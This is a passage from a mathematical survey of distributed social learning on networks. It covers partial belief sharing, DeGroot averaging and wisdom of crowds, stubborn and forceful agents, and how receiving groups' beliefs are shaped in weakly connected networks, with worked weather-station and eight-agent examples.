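For the topic $\tau$, agent $k$ takes its neighbour's number, uses its own beliefs for everything else, and rescales:

$$\hat\psi_{lk}(\theta)=\frac{1}{1-\psi_k(\tau)+\psi_l(\tau)}\times\begin{cases}\psi_l(\theta) & \text{if }\theta=\tau\\ \psi_k(\theta) & \text{if }\theta\neq\tau\end{cases}$$

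This differs slightly from the memory-aware rule, which keeps the neighbour's number exactly as received and rescales only the rest. The agent with beliefs of 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01 who hears 0.5 for B now reconstructs 0.54, 0.45 and 0.01.

Kayaalp and colleagues proved that if a false hypothesis has a positive chance of becoming the topic, all agents reject it at the same rate as with full sharing, namely its centrality-weighted average divergence, no matter how often it comes up. While the group discusses something else, each agent keeps collecting evidence against the hypothesis and loses none of it. When the topic returns, the agents average what they have accumulated.

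Suppose the stations discuss sun, cloud and snow equally often on a rainy day. Station 3 gathers 1.76 units of evidence against cloud in every round and passes on about three rounds' worth at a time. In the long run the log-odds against cloud grow by 0.35 per round at every station, as before. If the stations rarely discuss cloud, this growth starts later, because station 1 has no evidence of its own against cloud and must wait until it first comes up.

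The stations in this example become certain of rain without ever sharing their beliefs about it. Under global identifiability, the theorem requires only that every false hypothesis is sometimes the topic. Kayaalp and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with ten agents and five hypotheses, in which the true hypothesis was never the topic and each of the four false ones was the topic a quarter of the time.

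Discussing only the true hypothesis can prevent a group from learning it. Kayaalp and colleagues give an example with three agents, all connected to each other, and four hypotheses, of which the fourth is true. Agent 1 can't tell hypothesis 1 from the truth, agent 2 can't tell hypothesis 2 from it, and agent 3 can't tell hypothesis 3 from it. Suppose each agent has ruled out the other two hypotheses and holds a belief of 0.1 in the truth and 0.9 in the hypothesis it confuses with the truth. If the agents always discuss the truth, each one hears 0.1 from the others, which matches its own belief, and fills in the rest from its own beliefs. Their beliefs therefore stay the same, whatever they observe, and the group remains split into three *opinion clusters*. Agents 2 and 3 both know that hypothesis 1 is false, but they never share their beliefs about it. A single round of discussing hypothesis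 1 would bring agent 1's belief in it close to zero.

Discussing false hypotheses was dangerous under the simple rule, but here agents have to discuss them. The paper describes agents who fill gaps with their own beliefs as conservative. In its example, disagreement arises without a stubborn agent or a false report.

In return, the agents never become certain of a falsehood, whatever the topics. They may be badly wrong for a time, but their belief in the truth does not tend to zero. Kayaalp and colleagues track the centrality-weighted average of $-\log\mu_k(\theta_0)$, the measure of distance from the truth used in the argument for arithmetic averaging, and show that its expected value never rises from one round to the next. With four hypotheses and equal starting beliefs, this means the weighted geometric mean of the agents' beliefs in the truth has at most about a 10 per cent chance of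 ever falling below one in a million.

### Keeping estimates of what neighbours believe

An agent can also fill the gaps with what each neighbour last told it. *Distributed Learning with Partial Information Sharing* (Rao and Vyavahare, 2024) combines this idea with the minimum rule. Each agent keeps the private belief that the minimum rule requires, a public belief that it shares, and a running estimate of every neighbour's public belief. In each round it hears its neighbours' beliefs in one randomly chosen hypothesis, replaces that entry in each estimate with the new value, and rescales the estimates. Its new public belief in each hypothesis is the lowest of its private belief, its previous public belief and its estimates of its neighbours' beliefs, again rescaled.

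On a strongly connected network, all agents then learn the truth and reject each false hypothesis at a rate at least equal to the largest divergence in the network. For cloud, that rate is at least 1.76 per round, compared with 0.35 for the trending-topic rule. The theorem assumes that observations are independent across agents and rounds, that there are finitely many possible observations, and that for every pair of hypotheses, some agent can tell them apart. Each agent can draw its own topic.

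An agent with 50 neighbours and 20 hypotheses must store 1,000 numbers for the estimates. To save memory, Rao and Vyavahare also study a version in which agents use their own public beliefs in place of those their neighbours don't share, as in the trending-topic rule. These agents learn the truth too, but the theorem for them gives no rate. In a simulation of 100 agents with four neighbours each and 20 hypotheses, full sharing was fastest, followed by the version with estimates and then the version without them.

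If the topic never changes, neither version learns the truth. Rao and Vyavahare also compare only speeds, and with full sharing the minimum rule was faster but did not make fewer errors.

### Saying which hypothesis one believes

People often convey even less than a probability, saying only "I think it will rain." In *Social Learning with Sparse Belief Samples*, Salhab, Ajorlou and colleagues model this by having each agent name one hypothesis per round, drawn at random according to its belief. An agent who gives rain a belief of 0.7 says "rain" 70 per cent of the time. Listeners treat each statement as if the speaker were certain and use arithmetic averaging.

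This can fail even on a strongly connected network with global identifiability. If an agent gives itself a weight of 0.3 and all its neighbours happen to say "snow", its belief in snow is at least 0.7 in the next round, so it will probably say "snow" too. Salhab and colleagues proved that if all agents trust their neighbours more than their own data, there is a positive probability that they never learn the truth. The group can still learn if it includes confident experts who are good at telling particular alternatives from the truth, even if no expert could identify the truth alone.

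JafariNodeh, Ajorlou and Jadbabaie (2024), in *Belief Samples Are All You Need For Social Learning*, avoid the problem by having each agent count how often each neighbour has named each hypothesis, starting every count at one. Each agent also keeps a private belief based on its own data. It converts each neighbour's counts to shares, then takes a weighted geometric average of these shares and its private belief. With this rule, all agents learn the truth with probability one if the network is strongly connected, every agent gives itself some weight, and each pair of hypotheses can be told apart by some agent.

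The proof starts from the agents who can reject a given false hypothesis. Their private beliefs in it fall exponentially, while a tally can change the odds only by a power of the number of rounds, so the private evidence eventually outweighs the tally. These agents therefore name the hypothesis only finitely often. Its share in their tallies shrinks, their neighbours name it less often, and the effect spreads through the network.

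However, agents without evidence of their own learn extremely slowly. JafariNodeh and colleagues prove only that their belief in a false hypothesis falls at least as fast as some negative power of time, and a rough calculation for the weather stations shows that the exponent can be close to zero. Station 3 stops reporting "cloud" early, so the share of "cloud" in its tally falls as $1/t$. Station 2 gives station 3 a weight of only 0.2, and station 1 hears only station 2. The belief in cloud then falls roughly as $t^{-0.24}$ at station 2 and $t^{-0.07}$ at station 1. At that rate, station 1 would need more than a hundred trillion rounds to bring its belief down to 0.1. With full sharing, its odds against cloud typically reach 1,000 to 1 in 23 rounds.

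### The rules side by side

Full sharing takes $H-1$ numbers per message, because the last belief follows from the others. Carpentiero and colleagues get the same count for agents who exchange likelihood ratios. The guarantees in the table assume a strongly connected network. All except those for the simple and own-belief rules also assume global identifiability.

| Rule | Sent per link and step | Guarantee | How it fails |
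|---|---|---|---|
| Full sharing, geometric averaging | $H-1$ numbers | All learn the truth, at the centrality-weighted average divergence | Sends the most, and one belief of zero vetoes a hypothesis for all |
| Even split (simple rule) | One number | All accept a true shared hypothesis | Certainty of a false one that is closer to the truth than its rival |
| Own-belief rule | One number | All accept a true shared hypothesis and reject a false one that is far enough from the truth | Certainty of a false one if self-weights are too low, with a wide range undecided |
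| Memory-aware rule | One number | Belief in a false shared hypothesis tends to zero, and a threshold test gives the right answer | The highest belief can be in a false hypothesis |
| Random topic, gaps filled from own beliefs | One number on a common topic | Same long-run rate as full sharing if every false hypothesis gets a turn | Lasting opinion clusters if only the truth is ever the topic |
| Random topic, estimates of neighbours, minimum rule | One number, with a label if agents choose their own topics | Rejection at the largest divergence in the network or faster | No learning if the topic never changes, and more memory needed |
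| Random sample, arithmetic averaging | The name of one hypothesis | Learning is possible with confident experts | The group may never learn if all trust others more than their own data |
| Random sample, tallies | The name of one hypothesis | All learn the truth with probability one | Uninformed agents can take astronomically long |

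## Central agents and groups without new evidence

An agent can be influential in two ways. It can have high centrality in a strongly connected network, where it also hears the others, at least indirectly, or it can be *stubborn*, meaning that others hear it but it listens to nobody. How much harm either kind can do depends on whether the group keeps making new observations.

If agents keep receiving new evidence and share their full beliefs on a globally identifiable problem, centrality affects only how fast a strongly connected group learns the truth, as earlier sections showed. But if each agent makes only one observation, at the start, no later evidence can correct a central agent's error.

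### One observation each

In DeGroot's model, opinions can be any numbers, such as estimates of a temperature. One round of averaging is

$$x_k(t+1)=\sum_l a(l,k)\,x_l(t)$$

A strongly connected group comes to agree on the centrality-weighted mean of its starting opinions, because each round of averaging leaves that mean, $\sum_l v(l)\,x_l$, unchanged.

Suppose the temperature is 20 degrees and the three agents with centralities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 read 22, 19 and 20. They agree on 20.7. Half of agent 1's error stays in the result, and further communication does not remove it.

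If the starting errors are independent and each has standard deviation $\sigma$, the error of the agreed value has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{\sum_l v(l)^2}$. This is $0.62\sigma$ here, compared with $0.58\sigma$ for three equally central agents. Equal centralities are best only if all readings are equally reliable. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025) gives the general optimum. When errors are independent, this optimum makes each agent's centrality inversely proportional to its error variance. The centralities in the example would be optimal if agent 1's variance were three fifths of agent 2's and two fifths of agent 3's.

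### When a growing group becomes accurate

Large groups don't need ideal weights. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, consider a sequence of networks with more and more agents, under three conditions:

- In every network, the opinions settle, whatever they are at the start.
- The starting opinions are independent, lie between 0 and 1, and equal the true value on average.
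- The variance of every starting opinion is at least some fixed positive number, so no agent is arbitrarily well informed.

They call the sequence *wise* if the largest distance between an agent's final opinion and the true value tends to zero in probability as the number of agents grows. They prove that the sequence is wise exactly when the largest centrality in the group tends to zero.

For strongly connected networks the proof is short. A number between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so if the largest centrality is $v_{\max}$, the variance of the agreed value is at most

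$$\frac14\sum_l v(l)^2\le\frac{v_{\max}}{4}\sum_l v(l)=\frac{v_{\max}}{4}$$

This tends to zero if $v_{\max}$ does. Otherwise, the most central agent's error alone contributes at least $v_{\max}^2$ times the minimum variance, which does not tend to zero.

### A star and a ring

Suppose that all links run both ways and that every agent divides its attention equally among itself and its neighbours. An agent's centrality is then its number of links, counting the one to itself, divided by the total for all agents. In a ring of $n$ agents everyone has three links, so every centrality is $1/n$. In a star, the centre has $n$ links and each of the others has two, so the centre's centrality is $n/(3n-2)$, which never falls below one third. (If the agents in a star ignored their own opinions, the centre and the others would swap opinions forever.)

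| Agents | Largest centrality, star | Largest centrality, ring | Typical error, star | Typical error, ring | Rounds to halve disagreement, star | Rounds to halve disagreement, ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.1 | 0.42σ | 0.32σ | 1 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.34σ | 0.1σ | 1 | 530 |
| 10,000 | 0.33 | 0.0001 | 0.33σ | 0.01σ | 1 | 5.3 million |

A star of 10,000 agents is only as accurate as the plain average of nine opinions. The ring is far more accurate but extremely slow. Golub and Jackson point out that speed and accuracy are unrelated in general. A group in which everyone listens equally to everyone is fast and accurate, while one in which everyone listens mostly to themselves and otherwise to a single leader is slow and inaccurate.

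The same calculation applies to hypotheses, because geometric averaging of beliefs without new data is DeGroot averaging of log-odds. If A is true, A predicts readings with mean 0, B predicts readings with mean 0.5, both with variance 1, and each agent takes one reading, then 100 agents in a star settle on B about 23 per cent of the time, and 100 agents in a ring do so about 0.6 per cent of the time. If the agents in the star took a new reading in every round, each would favour B only about 0.1 per cent of the time after 20 rounds, and less and less often after that.

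### Leaders who are hard to spot

The number of agents who listen to someone can be a misleading measure of that agent's influence when agents don't divide their attention equally. In one of Golub and Jackson's examples, a leader gives a share $\delta$ of its attention to its followers, and each follower gives a share $\eta$ to the leader. Everyone keeps the rest for themselves. The leader's centrality is $\eta/(\eta+\delta)$. If both shares are only 1 per cent, the leader still has half of all the influence.

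In another example, the agents are arranged in a line. Each gives 90 per cent of its attention to the agent before it and 10 per cent to the one after, except that the first gives the 90 per cent to itself. Each agent is then nine times as central as the next, so the first has about 89 per cent of the influence even in a line of a million agents, although only the second listens to it directly.

The general obstacle is a *prominent group*, a set of agents of limited size to whom everyone else gives at least a fixed share of attention, directly or through others. No sequence with such a group is wise. Golub and Jackson also give two conditions that together guarantee wisdom:

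- *Balance*: no small set of agents receives more than a fixed multiple of the attention it gives to the rest. "Small" means below some limit that may grow as slowly as one likes but must grow without bound.
- *Minimal out-dispersion*: there are a number $q$ and an amount $r>0$ such that any set of limited size with at least $q$ agents gives more than $r$ of its attention, in total, to any set that makes up almost the whole population, once the population is large enough.

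The line meets the first condition but not the second, because agents in a block at its start listen almost entirely to agents within the block and the few next to it.

The theorem also assumes that everyone starts with an opinion. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) drops this assumption and finds that the final opinion may reflect only a fraction of the available information, even on networks that would otherwise be wise. Each informed agent's opinion is weighted roughly in proportion to the part of the network closer to it than to any other informed agent, where agents with many links count more. If only the agents at positions 0, 10 and 50 on a ring of 100 start with an opinion, their weights are about 0.30, 0.25 and 0.45, and the third agent's weight is largest only because it is far from the other two.

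### One agent who stops listening

Suppose that agent 3, the least central of the three, stops listening to the others and never changes its opinion. Agent 2 still gives agent 3 0.2 of its attention, and agent 1 hears agent 3 only through agent 2. Agents 1 and 2 both end up with exactly agent 3's opinion, and their distance from it halves about every ten rounds. If agent 2 gave agent 3 less attention, this would take longer, but the result would be the same.

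*Granular DeGroot Dynamics* (2021) presents an equally simple rule meant to withstand such agents. An agent moves only if its opinion differs from its neighbours' average by more than a fixed amount $\varepsilon$, and then only far enough to reduce the difference to $\varepsilon$. Suppose everyone in a ring holds 0.5 except one stubborn agent, who holds 1, and agents average their two neighbours' opinions. Under DeGroot's rule, the agents beside the stubborn one move to 0.75 in the first round, and everyone's opinion eventually approaches 1. With $\varepsilon=0.25$, nobody moves. But under this rule, honest agents with slightly different opinions may never fully agree.

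### Agents who seldom listen

*Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and ParandehGheibi, 2009) studies a milder case. Agents meet in random pairs and usually both adopt the average of their opinions, but in some meetings a *forceful* agent keeps its opinion while the other moves towards it. In this model, the truth is the average of all starting opinions. Without forceful agents, the group reaches it exactly, because a meeting between two ordinary agents doesn't change the average.

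With forceful agents, everyone still reaches agreement with probability one if the network of meetings is strongly connected and even forceful agents sometimes learn from others. But the value they agree on is random because it depends on the order of the meetings. On average, it is a weighted mean of the starting opinions, and forceful agents tend to get more than an equal share of the weight.

A forceful agent has more weight the less it moves towards others. If everyone in a group of $n$ agents meets everyone else equally often, and one forceful agent moves towards the others a fraction $q$ as much as they move towards it, its expected weight is $1/(1+(n-1)q)$. When $q$ is one half, this is $2/(n+1)$, which is twice the weight of anyone else but negligible in a large group. When $q$ is 0.01 in a group of 101, the forceful agent has as much weight as the other 100 together.

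A forceful agent's location matters too. Acemoglu and colleagues compute the weights for six agents in two clusters of three, joined by a single link. If the forceful agent influences a neighbour in its own cluster, its weight is 0.197 and the neighbour's is 0.137, while the other four agents keep the fair share of 0.167. If it influences the agent at the other end of the link between the clusters, each agent in its cluster has a weight of 0.208 and each agent in the other cluster has 0.125. Its two neighbours gain as much as it does because its own opinion changes mainly through them.

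Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that misinformation disappears in large, well-connected societies if the number of forceful agents and the reach of each stay constant, because the rest of society moderates a forceful agent's views before they spread far. Their general bound doesn't prove this. It divides the forceful agents' average influence, which falls as $1/n$, by the network's mixing speed per meeting, which falls at least as fast, so the bound doesn't approach zero. The example with $q=1/2$ agrees with their conclusion.

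### Stubborn agents who disagree

*Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (Acemoglu, Como and colleagues, 2010) analyses networks where stubborn agents may hold different opinions, again with random meetings. It assumes that every ordinary agent hears at least one stubborn agent, directly or through others. If all the stubborn agents who reach an ordinary agent hold the same opinion, that agent's opinion converges to it. If they hold different opinions, the ordinary agent's opinion never settles and never permanently agrees with anyone else's.

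If a person meets two stubborn agents, with opinions of 0 and 1, equally often and each time moves halfway towards the one they met, then in the long run the person's opinion is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. It keeps fluctuating because the order of the meetings is random. If the person averaged both agents' opinions in every round, as in DeGroot's model, their own opinion would settle at 0.5.

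The long-run *average* of each agent's opinion is predictable, and the ordinary agents' starting opinions have no effect on it. To find it, start a random walk at the agent and let it move to the people that agent listens to, in proportion to their influence, then to the people they listen to, and so on. The probability that the walk reaches a given stubborn agent before any other is that stubborn agent's weight. Acemoglu and colleagues work out several networks, with stubborn opinions that can be taken as 0 and 1:

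- In a line of four with the stubborn agents at the ends, the two people between them average 1/3 and 2/3.
- In a star with one stubborn agent at the centre and the other at the edge, everyone adopts the opinion of the centre. If both are at the edge, everyone else averages 0.5.
- In two fully connected groups of six, joined by one link between ordinary agents and with one stubborn agent in each group, most people give their own group's stubborn agent a weight of 0.9. With groups of 500, this rises to 0.998, so the society splits into two camps.

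In a large network that mixes quickly and has few links to stubborn agents, the random walk's position becomes almost independent of its starting point before the walk reaches a stubborn agent. Most people therefore have nearly the same long-run average opinion. They may still disagree at any given moment, since their opinions can fluctuate independently.

### Would fully rational agents do better?

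*Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) cites a result of DeMarzo and colleagues that rational agents in DeGroot's setting learn the truth in finite time, because they can work out everyone's original observations from the reports they hear. In a star of 100 agents who know the network and share their estimates, the centre could compute the plain average after one round and pass it on in the next. The typical error would be $0.1\sigma$ instead of $0.34\sigma$.

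Rational agents have a harder time learning if they see only one another's choices. In *Strategic Learning and the Topology of Social Networks*, Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2015) study a model in which the truth is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each agent receives one private signal, then chooses 0 or 1 in every round and sees its neighbours' past choices. Each agent wants to choose correctly as often as possible but cares less about later rounds. An agent learns if it chooses correctly from some round on.

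Mossel and colleagues call a network *$(d,L)$-egalitarian* if every agent observes at most $d$ others and, whenever agent $i$ observes agent $j$, a path of at most $L$ links leads back from $j$ to $i$. If signals are informative, independent given the truth, and distributed so that no single private belief has positive probability, then all agents learn with probability one in every equilibrium on an infinite, strongly connected egalitarian network. On finite networks of this kind, the probability that they all learn tends to one as the number of agents grows, with $d$, $L$, the discount factor and the signal distribution held fixed.

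The argument is simplest on an infinite grid where everyone uses the same strategy. Mossel and colleagues first show that all agents end up making the same choice. By some finite time, any given agent has almost certainly settled on that choice. Two agents who are far enough apart have received no information from a common source by then, so their choices are independent given the truth. Yet these choices almost certainly agree, which is possible only if each one is almost certain given the truth. Since signals are informative, it must be the correct choice.

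Learning can fail if a network violates either half of the definition. In the *royal family* network, a fixed number of royals observe one another, and each member of an arbitrarily large public observes their own next-door neighbours and all the royals. Only one royal observes a member of the public, so most links have no short path back. After seeing the royals' first choices, the public ignores its own signals. The chance that all the royals are wrong at first is small, but it doesn't shrink as the public grows.

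In the *mad king* network, all links run both ways, but the king observes an unlimited number of people, who observe only him. He also learns from a small court and, through a regent, from a large bureaucracy. In one equilibrium, the people choose 0 in the first two rounds, whatever their signals. If any of them chose 1, the king would choose 1 forever and they would learn nothing from him. Their choices therefore don't reveal their signals, and the group can be wrong with a probability that doesn't vanish as the population grows. Impatient agents would follow their signals instead, and they do learn on this network. Mossel and colleagues could not determine whether the king would have reason to carry out his threat.

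Both failures depend on agents seeing only yes-or-no choices. Mossel and colleagues cite work by Arieli and Mueller-Frank in which choices reveal exact beliefs and learning succeeds on any network. Golub and Jackson's line is egalitarian because everyone observes at most two others and the links run both ways. DeGroot agents on this line adopt little more than the first agent's opinion, but rational agents almost certainly find the truth if the line is long enough, even when they see only yes-or-no choices.

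## Influential groups under arithmetic averaging

Salami and colleagues study influential agents who learn, unlike the stubborn agents in the previous section, whose opinions are fixed. The network is weakly connected, with sending and receiving groups, and every agent uses diffusion social learning with arithmetic averaging.

The true hypothesis may also differ between groups. Suppose the hypotheses are sun, cloud and rain. One sending group is in a rainy city, another is in a cloudy city, and the followers of both live in a sunny town. Each sending group learns the weather in its own city, as strongly connected groups do, and honestly reports its beliefs. Salami and colleagues ask what the followers come to believe about the weather in their town.

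One-way networks of this kind can arise without anyone planning them, for example when a few critical links fail. Ying and Sayed (2014), in *Information Exchange and Learning Dynamics over Weakly-Connected Adaptive Networks*, mention this cause along with organisations that control the media and intruders who feed others false data and ignore the replies. They use "weakly connected" more strictly than graph theorists, who apply the term to any network that is connected if the direction of its links is ignored.

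### Where the receivers' attention ends up

If the senders come first in the numbering, the weight matrix, with speakers in rows and listeners in columns, falls into four blocks:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}T_{SS}&T_{SR}\\0&T_{RR}\end{pmatrix}$$

The block $T_{SS}$ contains the attention that senders give to members of their own group. $T_{SR}$ contains the attention that receivers give to senders, and $T_{RR}$ the attention that receivers give to themselves and one another. The zero block means that senders give no attention to receivers.

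Salami and colleagues use a network of eight agents as their main example. Agents 1 to 3 form one sending group, agents 4 and 5 form another, and agents 6 to 8 are the receivers, who divide their attention as follows:

| Listener | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 6 | Agent 7 | Agent 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Agent 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
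| Agent 8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Agent 7 hears no sender directly, and no receiver hears agent 1 or agent 5.

Repeated averaging multiplies the matrix by itself. In each round some of the receivers' attention goes to the senders, and none of it comes back, so the powers of $T_{RR}$ shrink to zero. Ying and Sayed proved this and found the limit:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}A^n=\begin{pmatrix}\Theta&\Theta W\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=T_{SR}\,(I-T_{RR})^{-1}$$

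Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\Theta$ contains the senders' centralities within their own groups. To derive $W$, call the unknown upper right block $X$. Another round of averaging cannot change the limit, so $\Theta T_{SR}+XT_{RR}=X$. Solving for $X$ gives $X=\Theta T_{SR}(I-T_{RR})^{-1}$.

The entries of $W$ are probabilities for the random walk that Acemoglu and colleagues used for stubborn agents, which moves from each agent to one that it listens to. The entry in row $l$ and column $k$ is the probability that a walk from receiving agent $k$ first leaves the receiving groups at sending agent $l$. This follows from writing the inverse as a series:

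$$W=T_{SR}+T_{SR}T_{RR}+T_{SR}T_{RR}^2+\cdots$$

The first term is the probability that the walk leaves in its first step, the second that it leaves in its second step, and so on. A walk from agent 7 cannot leave in its first step. It leaves in its second step with probability 0.26, through agent 6 or agent 8. This is the sum of the probabilities of reaching agents 1 to 3 (0.17) and agents 4 and 5 (0.09). Every walk eventually leaves, so each column of $W$ adds up to one.

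In one special case of the model with stubborn agents, people adopt the opinion of whomever they meet. Here the walk traces any present opinion back to the person it came from, then to the person before that, until it reaches a stubborn agent.

The entries for agents 1 and 5 are zero because no receiver hears them, so no walk can leave their groups through them. They still have influence through their own groups. Agent 1 has the highest centrality in its group, 0.37, so if the eight agents only averaged their opinions, its starting opinion would have a weight of 0.20 in agent 6's final opinion.

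### The limiting mixture

The main theorem of Salami and colleagues needs one premise beyond the conditions that let each sending group learn its own truth. For every receiver, the truths of all the sending groups must predict the same data as the receiver's own truth does. In the weather example, the followers' instruments would be unable to tell sun, cloud and rain apart. Then, with probability one, the belief of each receiver $k$ in each hypothesis $\theta$ converges:

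$$\mu_k(\theta)\;\longrightarrow\;\sum_{l\,:\,\theta_l=\theta}W(l,k)$$

Here $\theta_l$ is the truth of the sending group to which agent $l$ belongs. A receiver thus divides its belief among the sending groups' truths in proportion to how much of its attention ends up on each group. It gives no belief to its own truth unless a sending group shares it.

The proof begins with the total belief that a receiver places in the senders' truths. The receiver's own data cannot lower the logarithm of this total on average, because those hypotheses predict the data exactly. Averaging with neighbours can only help, as in the earlier proof for strongly connected groups. Let $J_{R,i}$ be the list of the receivers' expected values of minus this logarithm after round $i$, and let $J_{S,i}$ be the same list for the senders. Then

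$$J_{R,i}\;\le\;T_{RR}^{\top}J_{R,i-1}+T_{SR}^{\top}J_{S,i}$$

As the senders learn their truths, their list tends to zero. The powers of $T_{RR}$ also tend to zero, so the receivers' list does too. The receivers' belief in every hypothesis that is not some sender's truth therefore tends to zero.

All the remaining hypotheses predict the same data for a receiver, so its forecasts become correct and new observations stop changing its beliefs, after which only averaging changes them. If $x_S$ and $x_R$ are the limiting beliefs of senders and receivers in a given hypothesis, then $x_R=T_{SR}^{\top}x_S+T_{RR}^{\top}x_R$, and solving for $x_R$ gives $x_R=W^{\top}x_S$.

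In a strongly connected group, agents that forecast correctly also learn the truth under the conditions described earlier. Here the receivers forecast their own data perfectly but are certain that the true hypothesis is false. In each round, averaging replaces part of a receiver's belief in its true hypothesis with the senders' near-zero belief in it. The receiver's data never reverse this loss, because they fit the senders' true hypotheses just as well.

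The total attention that receivers give to senders affects only how fast their beliefs converge. In a smaller example, agents 1 and 2 are senders who listen to nobody, and agent 3 gives them weights of 0.1 and 0.2 and keeps 0.7 for itself. Agent 3's beliefs in the truths of agents 1 and 2 tend to 0.1/0.3 and 0.2/0.3, or one third and two thirds. With weights of 0.001 and 0.002, the limits would be the same, but agent 3's belief in its own truth would halve about every 230 rounds instead of every two.

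### Eight agents and three equations

In the network of eight agents, hypothesis 1 is true for agents 1 to 3, hypothesis 2 for agents 4 and 5, and hypothesis 3 for the receivers. Let $x_6$, $x_7$ and $x_8$ be the receivers' limiting beliefs in hypothesis 1. Agents 1 to 3 all end up with a belief of one in it, and agents 4 and 5 with a belief of zero. Each receiver's belief must equal the weighted average of the beliefs it hears:

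$$\begin{aligned}x_6&=0.3+0.2x_6+0.1x_7+0.1x_8\\ x_7&=0.3x_6+0.5x_7+0.2x_8\\ x_8&=0.4+0.2x_6+0.3x_7+0.1x_8\end{aligned}$$

The solution is $x_6=0.5534$, $x_7=0.6450$ and $x_8=0.7824$. The rest of each receiver's belief, 0.4466, 0.3550 and 0.2176 respectively, goes to hypothesis 2. Agent 8 leans most towards hypothesis 1 because agent 2 is the only sender it hears directly. Agent 7 hears only agents 6 and 8, so its belief falls between theirs.

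Salami and colleagues simulated this network for 7,000 rounds. Every agent started with a belief of one third in each hypothesis and tossed a coin in each round. The receivers' coins land heads with probability 1/3, 1/4 and 5/8 whichever hypothesis is true, so their tosses don't help identify the true hypothesis. All three receivers settled on the predicted beliefs. The long run was probably necessary because only agent 5 in its group can reject hypothesis 1, and its coin lands heads with probability 2/3 under hypothesis 2 and 5/8 under hypothesis 1, a divergence of only 0.004.

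The receivers talk to one another forever and still never agree. Here they differ only in degree, because all three think hypothesis 1 is the most likely. But if agent 6 moved only 0.1 of its attention from agent 3 to agent 4, the three receivers' beliefs in hypothesis 1 would be 0.40, 0.53 and 0.71, so agent 6 would choose hypothesis 2 and the others hypothesis 1. Under geometric averaging, by contrast, Matta and colleagues found that each receiver puts all its belief in a single hypothesis.

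### When a receiver's data contradict the senders

Salami and colleagues use the three-agent network to show what happens when the premise does not hold. The senders, agents 1 and 2, become certain of hypotheses 1 and 2 respectively, as before. Hypothesis 3 is true for agent 3, whose coin lands heads with probability 0.4 under hypothesis 1, 0.3 under hypothesis 2 and 0.8 under hypothesis 3. Agent 3 can now distinguish hypothesis 3 from both hypothesis 1 and hypothesis 2.

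Its belief can never settle. Suppose it did, at values $b$, $c$ and $d$ for the three hypotheses. Agent 3 would then forecast heads with probability $m=0.4b+0.3c+0.8d$. Heads and tails both keep coming up, so the update would have to leave the beliefs unchanged after either. For hypothesis 3, which the senders have rejected, this means

$$d=0.7\times\frac{0.8\,d}{m}=0.7\times\frac{0.2\,d}{1-m}$$

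If $d$ were positive, $m$ would have to be 0.56 and $1-m$ would have to be 0.14, but these do not add up to one. So $d$ must be zero. For hypothesis 1, the condition is

$$b=0.1+0.7\times\frac{0.4\,b}{m}=0.1+0.7\times\frac{0.6\,b}{1-m}$$

Since $b$ is at least 0.1, the two fractions can be equal only if $m=0.4$. This gives $b=0.1+0.7b$, so $b$ is one third and $c$ is two thirds. But with those beliefs, agent 3 would forecast heads with probability 0.33, not 0.4, a contradiction.

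Instead, agent 3's belief keeps swinging. A long run of heads moves its beliefs towards 0.20, 0.32 and 0.48, so it favours its own truth. One tail then changes them to 0.29, 0.56 and 0.15, and it favours hypothesis 2. It takes four more heads in a row before agent 3 narrowly favours its own truth again. An agent who hears disagreeing stubborn agents never settles either, because its meetings happen in random order. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that the long-run *distribution* of such an agent's opinion is nevertheless stable, and the same is probably true of agent 3.

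Salami and colleagues conclude that agents 1 and 2 cannot fully control agent 3. In this example, that conclusion depends on how much attention agent 3 gives them. In each round, averaging multiplies agent 3's belief in its own true hypothesis by 0.7, which lowers the logarithm of that belief by 0.357. When the belief is close to zero, agent 3's data raise the logarithm by 0.43 to 0.47 per round on average, so the belief always recovers.

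If agent 3 kept only 0.6 of its attention and divided the rest between the senders in the same ratio, averaging would lower the log of its belief in its own truth by 0.511 per round, while its data would raise it by at most 0.503 on average. That belief would therefore die out, even though agent 3's coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time and neither sender's truth predicts more than 40 per cent. Agent 3 would keep wavering between two false hypotheses. Whether a receiver keeps some belief in its own truth thus depends on whether its evidence outweighs the effect of the attention it gives away. The theorem assumes the extreme case in which the receiver has no such evidence.

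### Giving new data less weight

Salami and colleagues then change the learning rule so that the receivers' beliefs stay near a fixed mixture even without the premise. In a *damped update*, an agent mixes its old belief with the result of Bayes' rule, giving the new observation a weight $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$\psi_k(\theta)=(1-\gamma)\,\mu_k(\theta)+\gamma\,\frac{\mu_k(\theta)\,L_k(\xi\mid\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}\mu_k(\theta')\,L_k(\xi\mid\theta')}$$

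The agents then average as usual. With $\gamma=1$ this is the ordinary rule, and with $\gamma=0$ the agent ignores the observation or has none in that round. Salami and colleagues call the idea "self-awareness", a term that refers instead to the own-belief rule in work on partial sharing. They took the idea from economic models of self-control, in which a person resists the temptation to let one striking observation overturn a view based on long experience. Sending groups that use the damped update still learn their truths, as long as $\gamma$ does not fade to zero.

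For receivers, there is a bound on how far a belief can end up from the mixture that $W$ gives:

$$\bigl|\mu_k(\theta)-\text{mixture}_k(\theta)\bigr|\;\le\;\gamma\,n_k\qquad\text{in the long run}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the largest weight that any receiver gives to a new observation, and $n_k$ is the average number of steps that the random walk from agent $k$ takes to leave the receiving groups. (In the paper, $n_k$ appears as a row sum of the matrix $(I-T_{RR}^{\top})^{-1}$.) An observation can change a belief by at most $\gamma$, since it replaces a fraction $\gamma$ of one probability with another. Averaging passes these changes on among the receivers but loses some of them to the senders in each round, so the remaining changes add up to at most $\gamma n_k$.

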